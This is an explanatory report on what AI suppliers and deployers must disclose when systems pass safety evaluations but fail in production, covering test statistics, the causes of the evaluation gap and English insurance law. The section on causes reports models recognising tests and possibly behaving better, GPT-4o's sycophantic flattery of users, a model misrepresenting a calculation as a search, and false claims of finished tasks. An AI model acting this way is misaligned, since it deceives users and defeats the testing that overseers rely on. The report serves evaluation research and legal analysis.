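# Disclosure duties when AI systems pass safety evaluations and then fail in production

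## Safety tests, real use and who owes information to whom

Companies that sell or use artificial intelligence usually test a system before they release it, partly to look for harms such as dangerous advice, invented company policies and leaks of private data. A system can pass every test and still harm people once the public uses it. Those who then want to know what the tests covered and what has happened since include the businesses that bought the system, the insurers that cover its mistakes, public authorities and the people it harmed. Disclosure duties are the legal rules on who must give that information to whom, and when. They come from insurance law, contract and misrepresentation law, product liability law and newer laws on AI rather than from a single statute, and they differ between England, the United States and the European Union.

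Disclosure rules matter because few people have the relevant information. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that AI developers know which safety problems came up during development and how their models performed on internal tests, but never share much of this outside the company. Their concern is that policymakers lack this information. Business customers and insurers are in much the same position, except that they can ask questions before signing a contract and can refuse to sign.

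### Evaluation, pass and production

A safety evaluation is a planned test of how often, or under what conditions, an AI system behaves harmfully. Testers look for the conditions by writing or selecting prompts that are likely to make the system fail, but to measure frequency they need conversations that resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, argues that most tests before release give little evidence about frequency because the prompts are too narrow or too unusual. It proposes deployment simulation, in which testers take past conversations with real users, cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies.

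It also matters whether the testers evaluated a model, a system or an agent, because a test of the model alone does not test an agent built on it. A model is the underlying program that turns an input into an output. A system is the model together with the software around it, such as a chat window, content filters or a link to a customer database. An agent is a system that can act on its own, for example by ordering a replacement bank card.

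The Brazilian digital bank Nubank offers a real example of how a company tests a customer-service agent. As Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, describe the procedure, simulation software plays the customer and holds a conversation of several turns with the agent. When the agent looks something up or changes a record, the simulator returns an invented result, so that nothing touches the bank's real systems. The conversation ends when the simulated customer has got what it came for, when that has become impossible, or at a set limit. A second language model then grades the transcript, pass or fail, on separate points. For the bank's card-delivery agent there were five of these, including failures in reissuing a card, checks on what the customer had typed, and whether the replies were concise. (All the authors work for Nubank or for Guardrails AI, which makes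 the simulator. That is a reason for caution about their success figures, less so about their account of the method.)

A system passes an evaluation when its result meets the threshold set for that evaluation, so a system that passes may still fail sometimes. The team at Nubank sets its criterion in advance and compares each candidate with the version already in service. A candidate that meets the criterion becomes eligible for a live trial, so a version could pass because it failed less often than a flawed predecessor. A different team might set its threshold at zero failures, or at one in a hundred. What the graders check matters just as much. A long-winded reply can fail on concision, while a harmful reply will pass if no grader looks for that kind of harm. Someone who hears that a system "passed" therefore learns little without also knowing what the test was and what threshold it used.

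Production is real use by customers or staff, as opposed to testing, though the boundary is not always clear. Nubank's live trial is an A/B test, in which some customers get the new version and others the old. It counts as production, although engineers would call it a test, because it involves real customers and could harm them.

The evaluation gap is the difference between the behaviour that tests led people to expect and the behaviour observed in production. One possible cause is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is probably being tested and behaves differently as a result.

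### The parties and their contracts

An AI system typically reaches the public through a chain of firms, and each link is a separate contract.

| Party | What it does | Its contracts | What it sees first-hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the underlying model | Licence or service terms with firms that build on the model | Tests of the model |
| Supplier | Provides a model or an AI system to others (a developer is one kind of supplier) | Sale or subscription contracts with deployers; its own insurance | Tests of the finished system; often the conversation logs |
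| Deployer | Puts the system to use in its own operations | With the supplier, with its own customers, and with its insurer | Complaints, refunds, calls to human staff |
| Insurer | Pays for the losses a policy covers, in return for a premium | Policies with suppliers and deployers; a contract with a reinsurer | What applicants tell it; later, their claims |
| Reinsurer | Insures the insurers | Contracts with many insurers | Losses across many insurers |
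| Regulator | Enforces duties that statutes impose | None; its powers come from statute | Reports and its own investigations |
| Injured person | Bears the harm | Often one with the deployer, seldom any with the supplier or developer | Usually a single conversation |

One firm can both supply an agent and deploy it. Nubank, for example, built its agent on OpenAI's models and runs it for its own customers. Many businesses instead buy a finished agent, so the people who understand the tests and the people who hear the complaints work for different companies.

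The injured person will usually turn first to the deployer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tribunal held Air Canada to a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. It is less clear whether the deployer can recover the cost from its suppliers. Bengio and colleagues note that harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

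*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes policies written specifically for AI risks, for which insurers often rely on simulated tests of how likely errors are. An overstated test result can therefore affect whether an insurer offers cover and what premium it charges. Reinsurers also worry that a defect in one model could bring claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues put the share of deployments that depend on just three model providers at over 80%. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and gains if readers take such risks seriously, but the point about concentration does not depend on the exact percentage.

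### Four kinds of duty

Lawyers and businesses speak loosely of a "duty to disclose". The phrase covers at least four obligations, and different things set them off.

A duty to answer truthfully arises when someone asks a question. For example, if an insurer asks on its application form whether a business has tested its chatbot on real customer messages, one that has used only invented messages must answer "no". A company that volunteers claims about its product must also avoid misleading people, even if it had no duty to say anything.

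A duty to volunteer a fact applies even when nobody asks about it. Under such a duty, a business would tell its insurer that a chatbot now decides refund claims, even if the insurer's form did not mention AI. In the United Kingdom, the Insurance Act 2015 requires businesses to make a fair presentation of the risk before entering an insurance contract. This means disclosing material circumstances, which are facts that would influence a prudent insurer's decision about whether to take the risk or on what terms.

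Danger creates a duty to warn. For example, a supplier that learns its agent is telling people two cleaning products are safe to mix, when they are not, would write to every deployer at once. If the supplier discovers the danger only after supplying the product, this is called a post-sale duty to warn.

A duty to report concerns an event. For example, an AI agent's answer puts a customer in hospital, and the company responsible notifies the authority before the statutory deadline. Statutes generally limit this duty to serious incidents, which each law defines differently. Contracts can also create reporting duties. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the survey of the same name, the law firm Hogan Lovells advises companies to write audit and incident-reporting obligations into their AI contracts and to know when they must notify their insurers.

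The duties also serve different purposes, so a company that performs one may still breach another. Truthful answers and volunteered facts protect a decision, such as an insurer's decision to offer cover at a certain price. A warning protects someone's health or money, and is of little use if it waits until the next annual renewal. A report lets an authority spot a pattern that no single firm can see. A supplier could file a flawless report with a regulator but fail to warn customers who are still running the faulty agent.

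A half-truth is accurate word for word but misleads because of what the speaker left out. Half-truths are hard to classify because, in these cases, the duty to answer truthfully starts to require the speaker to volunteer some information.

### Silent cover

Many of the insurance policies in question were written without AI in mind. Insurance that may pay for AI losses although the policy never mentions AI is called silent cover. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, use the term "silent-AI exposure" for a loss involving AI that falls under a policy which did not clearly contemplate AI as a cause, a tool or an exclusion. Insurance Times reports the view that common definitions of "computer system" in cyber policies already include generative AI, whether or not anyone intended it. The position is less clear for a customer-service agent, because the same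 wrong answer might count as a technology error, a professional mistake or an ordinary liability to a member of the public, and each description points to a different policy. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* places customer-facing problems under general liability. The first silent cyber problem followed the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, when insurers found that losses from computer attacks could fall under policies whose drafters had never considered them. Lloyd's of London later required property reinsurance contracts to state whether they included or excluded such losses.

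When a policy is silent on AI, the policyholder may discover a gap in cover only when it makes a claim, and the insurer carries a risk it has not modelled, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) points out. The amounts may be large. Trout and colleagues state that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. Hindustan Times gives the same share for AI risks in general and attributes it to the broker Aon. Three of Trout's co-authors work for Aon, so both figures are probably the same estimate, and it comes from firms that do business in AI cover. Even a much lower figure would matter for disclosure. Underwriters, who decide whether to accept a risk and at what price, will not ask about AI if they have not thought about it. The duty to answer truthfully then does not help the insurer, which learns before a claim only what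 the business volunteers.

### An invented case

Suppose a supplier builds a customer-service agent, tests it on 3,000 conversations before release, and finds no harmful answers. It tells its insurer and its customers, which are businesses that will put the agent on their own help pages, that the agent "passed safety testing". In the first month of production, the agent holds 2 million conversations and gives 8,000 harmful answers, or one for every 250 conversations. The supplier's engineers notice the failures in week two. If traffic and the failure rate are steady, more than half of that month's harmful answers are still to come.

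Many of the facts are still unknown. A wrong refund deadline and a wrong dose of medicine could both count as harmful answers, but the law will treat them differently. Someone may be in hospital after acting on the answers, or nobody may have acted on them. The insurer may have asked detailed questions about the testing or none at all, and the policy may or may not mention AI. The engineers may have told the board the same afternoon, or they may have opened a ticket and carried on.

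The case raises three questions. What did the supplier have to disclose about its 3,000 conversations before anyone relied on the words "passed safety testing"? What must it disclose now that its engineers have seen the failures? Which of the deployers, their customers, its insurer, a regulator and the public must it tell?

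## What a pass establishes and how production differs

The supplier in the invented case found no harmful answers in 3,000 test conversations. This result rules out high failure rates but not low ones, and a short calculation gives the approximate boundary between them.

### Zero failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose the agent gives a harmful answer in a fraction p of conversations, and the test conversations are independent draws from the same mix as real use. The probability of no harmful answer is 1 − p in one conversation and (1 − p)^n in n conversations. The convention is to find the value of p at which this second probability falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, that value is almost exactly 3/n when n is large, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 conversations, it is 0.1%, or one harmful answer per thousand conversations.

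This figure is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty such tests would produce no failures. This is slightly different from a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.1%, which would also depend on what people knew about the agent before testing it. The table applies the formula to several possible rates at a production volume of 2 million conversations a month.

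| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 3,000 tests | Harmful answers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | 200 |
| 0.05% | 22% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.25% | 4,000 |
| 0.4% | 0.0006% | 8,000 |

At a rate of 0.05%, more than one test in five would find no harmful answers, yet the agent would give 1,000 of them every month. The test was sound and the agent's behavior is consistent with the test result, so there is no evaluation gap. Courts would have to decide whether saying only "passed safety testing" misleads a customer in that situation, but the supplier could have calculated the 0.1% bound on the day the test ended.

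The last row shows the invented case. If each of the 8,000 harmful answers came from a different conversation, the rate is 0.4%, and 3,000 tests should have turned up about 12 failures. The chance of finding none is about 6 in a million. Bad luck cannot explain that, so at least one assumption behind the calculation must be false.

Independence is the easiest assumption to get wrong. Suppose the testers wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each of them 30 times. If the agent's failures depend on the scenario and barely on the wording, the team has effectively run closer to 100 tests than 3,000. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, and an agent with a true failure rate of 0.4% would show no failures about two times in three.

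The bound also applies only to the mix of conversations as a whole. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) applied the rule of three to Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six authors. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen real conversations and found none in which a user at risk of suicide or self-harm went without crisis resources, which gives an upper bound of 0.5% of conversations. But only six of the 600 conversations involved such a risk. Users received crisis resources in all six, but by the same reasoning the failure rate for people at risk could be as high as 39%. Likewise, if 30 of the supplier's 3,000 test conversations were about medicines, its clean result gives an upper bound of about 10% for those conversations.

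### Whether both counts measure the same thing

A person or, more often, another model has to decide which answers count as harmful. A grader that catches only one harmful answer in four would make a true rate of 0.4% look like 0.1%, and a test that found no harmful answers could then be explained by bad luck. False alarms matter just as much after release. In the audit of Ash, the automatic grader wrongly flagged 5 of the 594 conversations that clinicians judged to contain no risk. That error rate is low, but over 2 million conversations it would produce almost 17,000 false alarms, about twice the number of harmful answers in the invented case. If the 8,000 in that case is a grader's raw count, people need to read a sample before concluding that the agent is failing.

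A supplier can also create an apparent gap between test and production results by changing the grader. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one grading model judged the answers of six other models under 12 different sets of grading instructions. Depending on the instructions, it marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful. Much of the variation came from rewording that didn't change the meaning or structure of the instructions. Rewording alone could therefore turn a pass into a fail, and comparing test and production results means little unless both used the same grader and instructions.

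### How well tests predict production

Suppose people have checked the count and the 8,000 harmful answers are real. Gaps like this between test results and production are common enough that Bengio and colleagues list the evaluation gap among the main technical obstacles to managing AI risk. They find that tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in the real world, for three reasons. First, many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) do not measure what they are supposed to, for example because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Second, good scores do not carry over reliably to real users. In one medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers over more than 300,000 real interactions. Third, testers cannot think of everything. For example, researchers have got past safety training just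 by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

Their report surveys other people's research, so it supports the claim that gaps are widespread but does not show how large they usually are. OpenAI has made the most detailed attempt to measure their size.

Williams and colleagues tested whether deployment simulation, in which a new model answers past real conversations, could forecast how often the model would misbehave once released. They studied GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. A grading model labelled the simulated replies and later labelled the real ones under the same instructions.

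The forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore fixed after the model was in use but before the team saw the results.

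The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were near tenfold, and one for GPT-5.4 reached a factor of 21. The team also tested whether the method could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common than under the previous model, and compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the kinds of content for which both methods gave an answer and whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing tests in 7 of 13 (54%).

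The results are weaker where rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5. The study's figures imply that simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 8 of these 14 cases and the existing tests in 9, which is close to chance. The most telling comparison is with a forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed markedly but in only 3 of the 9 that did not. On the overall score that the team had chosen in advance, simulation was no better (p = 0.66). A supplier does not know before release which behaviours will change markedly, so it cannot limit simulation to the cases where it works well.

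Another reason for caution is that OpenAI was evaluating itself. All the authors work there, and the study used the company's own models, conversations and grader. Registering predictions in advance makes it harder to pick flattering results, and the team did publish the unfavourable comparison. But the same grader produced the forecast and scored the outcome, so if it misses some kind of harm both times, the forecast will still look accurate. The study also excluded traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and from the API, which other businesses use to build products on OpenAI's models, so it contains no direct evidence about customer-service agents.

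Even so, the method would probably have helped the invented supplier. Its failure rate of 0.4%, or 400 in 100,000 conversations, is close to that of the most common misbehaviour the study recorded for GPT-5.4. In about 322 of every 100,000 replies, the model stated as fact something its own reasoning had marked as untrue. The comparison is rough because the study counts replies, not conversations. A forecast ten times too low would still have predicted 800 harmful answers a month. At that underestimated rate, though, 3,000 conversations would show only about one failure, so the supplier would have needed far more. It would also have needed real conversations to replay, and a firm launching its first agent has none of its own. It might ask deployers for past chats between customers and human staff.

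An insurer or auditor without access to private logs could still get a rough forecast from public conversations, at least for ordinary chat. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

No one can reliably find very rare failures without prompts designed to provoke them. OpenAI puts the practical limit for finding failures without such prompts, in its experiments, at one in 200,000 messages.

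### Different users and inputs

The simplest cause of a real gap is that customers ask a different mix of questions than testers do. Suppose the agent gets 2% of refund questions wrong and everything else right. The testers included 30 refund questions among their 3,000, or 1%. With so few, they had about a 55% chance of seeing no failures. Among real customers, one conversation in five is about a refund, so the agent fails in 0.4% of all conversations (2% of one-fifth), which gives the 8,000 harmful answers. The agent is no worse in production than it was in the test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes correcting for this by weighting the failure rate for each kind of request by how common that kind is in real use. In its worked example, models refused sexual and violent requests at similar rates in tests, but users met sexual content about ten times as often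 as violent content because they asked for it more.

Real users also reveal things about themselves that a single test prompt leaves out. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) provides one of the few measurements of this that do not come from a developer. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, found 15,555 conversations about health, and had a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rate the safety of the answers. About one conversation in five contained an answer rated high-risk. The researchers then gave the model a profile of each user, drawn from that person's earlier conversations, and had it rate the answers again. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and roughly a quarter of the conversations first rated safe were now rated unsafe for the person asking.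 For example, advice on fasting may be safe for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who mentioned an ulcer a month earlier.

These figures come from volunteers on a crowdsourcing site, and a conversation counts as high-risk if any answer in it does, which raises the high-risk share. The grader is a model, not a doctor, so the ratings describe risk and don't measure how many people were harmed. The researchers also lack OpenAI's pre-release results for the same kinds of question, so they cannot quantify the gap. Still, their result shows how a test that grades one answer at a time, without the user's history, can miss a large share of unsafe advice.

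### An unfaithful test environment

A test can use realistic questions and still run the agent in unrealistic conditions. One example is the 21-fold error in OpenAI's forecast of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and then presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2.

To find out why, they simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and compared the results with its actual behavior. The model and conversations were the same in both cases, so any remaining difference had to come from the test set-up. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been about 2.5 times. They suspect the problem was that the test generated replies with different software from the software that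 served real users, and they say they have since fixed this.

Agents that use tools are harder to test, because what they do next depends on what the tools return. A supplier cannot let an untested agent issue real refunds, for example, so it must simulate the refund system. OpenAI used a second model to simulate tool responses while a new agent worked through about 120,000 past coding sessions by the company's own staff. When the simulator had little information to work from, a judging model shown a real session beside a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time of that session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the real and simulated sessions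 apart.

That is encouraging, but the sample included only sessions for which OpenAI held the complete state of the code. A customer-service supplier would need its deployers' order records, stock levels and refund systems as they stood at the time of each conversation, and few suppliers are likely to have them. Nubank's simulator also invents what the bank's systems would return, and it could go wrong in the same way. An agent that always gets a tidy order record in testing may guess when the real database times out.

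### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness could make the gap larger than differences in questions or tools would suggest, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classed between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. It usually recognised tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. OpenAI reports that 5.1% of simulated conversations were classed as tests, so they look much like real use to the model.

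Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it while answering. In two groups of tests designed to catch deceptive or rule-breaking behaviour, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model that notices a test may still behave no differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models and finds that evaluation awareness consists of at least three traits that are only loosely related. Of 15 correlations between measures of awareness, one was statistically significant. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models think about being tested in several ways, with different effects on their behaviour, and that a single rate hides these differences.

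A supplier that blames evaluation awareness for the gap between its test and production results therefore has to show that the model recognised the test and that it behaved better as a result. One check is to take real customer questions that the agent got wrong, rewrite them in the style of the original test, and see whether the failures disappear.

Test recognition also explains some failures better than others. A model that recognises a test might refuse a dangerous request that it would otherwise have answered. Recognition seems less likely to help a model give the right refund deadline if it does not know the deadline, although it might try harder to look it up.

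### Changes after the test

A test result applies to one version of a system in one configuration, and both can change within days. The developer may update the underlying model, the supplier may edit the agent's standing instructions (its system prompt), and the deployer may ask for a friendlier tone. Even a change in tone can make a system less safe. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make mistakes such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a supplier that made this change and reran its old tests could have passed again.

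A model's behaviour can change in production even when its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more over the weeks of a single release than between one release and the next. They cannot say how much of this variation came from users and how much from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt during the same weeks.

Safeguards present during testing can also be missing in production. A supplier might test its agent with a filter that blocks answers about medicines, and a deployer might then switch the filter off because it slows replies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper mostly about much larger dangers, notes more generally that a safeguard may never have been tested with the deployed system's permissions and components. Testers should therefore assess the configured system and not only the model.

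Ash shows how much safety can depend on the combination of classifier and chatbot. A separate classifier screens its conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot is meant to offer crisis resources. In 20,000 real conversations, Stamatis and colleagues found 80 with a genuine risk that the classifier had missed. The chatbot offered help in 77 of them. A business that ran the chatbot without the classifier, or the classifier with a different chatbot, could not rely on those figures. If a supplier reports results both with and without each safeguard, a deployer can at least see how much protection it would lose by removing one.

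### Harms and uses outside the tested scope

The last cause is that people use the system for something the testers never considered, or it causes a kind of harm they never measured. Both happened in April 2025 after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT was then using. This account is OpenAI's own, from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published a week after releasing the update.

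OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Before release, tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live trial liked it. No test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A few of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said the update's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it has since called wrong.

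The favourable numbers and the sycophancy may have had the same source. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together tipped the model into sycophancy. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear agreement. A live trial that asks users whether they like the model is therefore a poor way to detect sycophancy. Production data did not help OpenAI here because nobody was looking for the right thing in it.

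People were also using ChatGPT differently. OpenAI says they had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a main focus of its safety work. Flattery that would only annoy someone asking about a spreadsheet can do real damage to someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine.

The company gives no figures for how often the model behaved this way and does not say whether anyone was harmed. It had never tested for sycophancy, so there is no tested rate to compare with production. Its own testers did give a warning before release, which the company would have left out if it had said only that the model passed its evaluations.

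### What the supplier could have known beforehand

A careful supplier could have discovered more about some of these causes than others before anyone used the agent. This matters because several disclosure duties depend on what a company knew or ought to have known.

| Cause | What the supplier could know before release | How to check after release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The upper bound, by arithmetic | Compare the production rate with the bound |
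| Different users and inputs | Where its test questions came from; how customers will really ask only if it has past conversations | Grade a random sample of real conversations with the original grader |
| Unfaithful test environment | Which tools and records were simulated | Run the released version on its own past conversations in the test set-up |
| Evaluation awareness | Whether the model can tell its tests from real use; much less about whether it acts on this | Put real failures into test format and see whether they disappear |
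| System changed after testing | Its own changes, as it makes them | Compare version records; run old and new versions on the same conversations |
| Safeguards tested but not deployed | The configuration it tested and the one it shipped | Inspect the deployer's live settings |
| Use or harm outside the tested scope | What the tests left out; new uses only in part | Read complaints and logs for subjects that no test covered |

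Most of the middle column describes the supplier's own test. The supplier knows, or can easily find out, how many independent scenarios it used, whether the questions were invented, which tools were simulated and which harms the grader checked for. It cannot know exactly how the public will behave. A supplier that calls a failure unforeseeable may therefore be right, but it may still have known that its test could not have detected that failure.

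Other firms hold some of the information needed to explain a failure. If the supplier built its agent on another company's model, that developer may have changed the model after the test without saying so. Only the deployer may know that somebody switched off a filter or put the agent on a page about medicines. The engineers who noticed the failures in week two may therefore need records from two other companies to identify the cause, but they can see without those records that customers are getting harmful answers.

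## What a business must tell its insurer about test results and later failures

The supplier in the invented case told its insurer that the agent "passed safety testing". In England, whether that was enough depends on the duty of fair presentation. This duty is an exception to the usual rule that businesses negotiating a contract need not volunteer what they know.

The duty goes back to Carter v Boehm (1766). The governor of a British fort in Sumatra had insured it against capture by a foreign enemy. The French took it, and the underwriter refused to pay because the governor had not told him how weak the fort was. Lord Mansfield reasoned that usually only the insured knows the facts that determine a risk, so the underwriter has to trust the insured to reveal them. The governor still won, largely because an underwriter in London could judge the chance of a French attack at least as well as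 he could.

Parliament put the rule into statute in 1906 and revised it for businesses in the *Insurance Act 2015*. Under the Act, a business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to show a prudent insurer that it needs to ask further questions. The disclosure must be reasonably clear and accessible. Material statements of fact must be substantially correct, and statements of expectation or belief must be made in good faith. Davey (2025), in *Fair presentation of the risk in the twenty-first century*, argues that the Act greatly changed the consequences of breaking the duty but changed the duty fairly little. Many older cases therefore remain good law.

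### Which test results are material

Materiality depends on the judgement of a prudent insurer, meaning a hypothetical competent underwriter, so it is no defence that the supplier thought a test result unimportant. *The Insurance Act 2015* (2026), a review of recent decisions by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, lists the principles that courts apply. A fact is material if a prudent insurer would want to take it into account, even if it would not be decisive, and facts that merely raise doubts can qualify. Courts assess materiality as of the time the parties made the contract, so a test result that was unimportant then does not become material because the agent later fails.

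This is a low threshold. CMS's *Insurance Act 2015*, a note by another law firm, describes Berkshire Assets v AXA (2021), in which a property developer did not tell its insurer that one of its directors faced criminal charges in Malaysia over an unrelated company. The authorities later dropped the charges, and the developer's claim was for water damage to flats. The insurer still did not have to pay, because the charges were material when the developer took out one policy and renewed another.

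Courts have rarely applied the Act to anything like a software test. In *The Insurance Act 2015*, Fearnhead (2025) looks back on ten years of the Act and reviews cases about matters such as directors' criminal charges and insolvencies, ships and contaminated petrol. Fearnhead adds that many commercial disputes now go to confidential arbitration, so a ruling on AI tests might stay private. Anyone advising an AI supplier therefore has to argue by analogy from existing cases.

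Suppose an early version of the agent gave dangerous answers to 9 of 300 questions about medicines, the supplier's engineers changed it, and a retest on 300 new questions found no failures. The Act excuses a business from volunteering facts that reduce the risk, which covers the repair but not the original failure. A prudent insurer would almost certainly want to know about the failure, if only to ask whether the repair will still work after the next update. It might also notice that 300 answers without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%.

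The supplier would do well to disclose the repair too, and evidence of it may help even if the supplier disclosed nothing. In The Nancy (2013), a shipowner did not tell its insurer that inspectors had detained the ship over fire-safety defects. As Davey recounts, the judge found that the insurer would have renewed on the same terms if it had known about both the detention and a surveyor's confirmation of the repairs, so the owner's silence gave the insurer no remedy. It is less settled whether a good explanation can stop a fact from being material at all. The judge in Berkshire was willing to consider the explanation when deciding materiality, but Davey thinks the evidence would have to be extremely strong.

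A pass is harder to judge when the supplier knew the tests had gaps. Suppose it tested its agent only on orders, refunds and deliveries, although it knew that one of its customers was a chain of pharmacies. The statement "passed safety testing" would be literally true. Under the Act, a statement is substantially correct if a prudent insurer would not consider the difference between the statement and the truth to be material. An insurer could argue that the phrase implied tests of everything the agent was about to do. It could also argue that the lack of tests involving medicines was itself a material circumstance.

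The supplier could avoid both arguments by adding one sentence. Under the Act, it does not have to describe every detail if its disclosure would prompt a prudent insurer to ask further questions. "Passed safety testing" gives the insurer nothing to follow up. It would probably be enough to add, "We tested 3,000 invented conversations about orders, refunds and deliveries, and our customers include pharmacies", because a careful underwriter would see that the tests had not covered medicines. The underwriter could also use the 3,000 figure to work out the 0.1% upper bound.

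Forecasts are held to a looser standard than statements of fact. If the supplier writes that it expects fewer than one harmful answer in 10,000 conversations, it must honestly believe this, but it does not have to be right. A supplier that had already calculated the 0.1% bound (one in 1,000) would need some other reason to believe its forecast.

### Whose knowledge counts

The law treats a company as knowing only what its senior management and the people who arrange its insurance know. Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how to run or organise the company's activities. In a small AI firm, this probably includes the head of engineering but not the engineers who run the tests.

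The company may still have to disclose a bad result that only those engineers know about, because it ought to know whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it would have revealed. According to the *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015), the official commentary published with the Act, such a search may include enquiries among staff. For a firm whose main product is an AI agent, the agent's test results are an obvious place to look. The firm would very likely be treated as knowing about a report of failures in a shared folder, even if no manager had opened it. The Notes also mention a limit from older case law, under which a search may not be expected to draw out an employee's admission of his own negligence. That limit might cover an engineer who quietly reran a failing test until it passed, but probably not the saved results of the failed runs.

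According to Simmons & Simmons, the Court of Appeal held in Delos v Allianz (2025) that a company's only director was not senior management because he made no independent decisions. The company owned a ship, the Win Win, and the director was a lawyer who took all his instructions from the ship's beneficial owners. He faced criminal charges that only he knew about. The court also held that a reasonable search did not extend to asking him whether he was facing prosecution. The law firm worries that companies could use such arrangements to keep knowledge from insurers. An AI supplier would find it difficult to keep its test results from insurers this way, because they describe the risk it wants to insure.

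Someone who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. If the head of product hears that the medicine results look bad and leaves the report unopened until the insurer has signed, the law treats the supplier as knowing what was in the report. This rule applies only where there is a suspicion, so a firm that never thought to test for medical errors may have less to disclose than one that did.

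These rules on knowledge limit what a business must volunteer, but they do not excuse a false statement. If the supplier writes "no harmful answers in testing" when its engineers had found three, the statement is false even if the board believed it. The *Explanatory Notes* confirm that even an innocent breach can give the insurer a remedy.

A deployer may need test results that belong to another company. The reasonable search covers information held by others only if it is available to the insured, and the *Explanatory Notes* describe the scope of this as flexible. A retailer that asks its supplier for the test logs and is refused probably does not have to disclose what the logs contain. But if its contract gives it a right to inspect them and it never used that right, an insurer could argue that the logs were available. The refusal is also worth disclosing, because a "circumstance" under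 the Act includes any communication the insured receives, and a prudent underwriter might well charge more for an agent whose maker won't share its test results.

Two businesses that deploy the same AI agent may share an insurance broker. A broker's knowledge normally counts as the client's, but if one business tells the broker about failures in confidence, the other does not count as knowing about them.

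### What the insurer already knows

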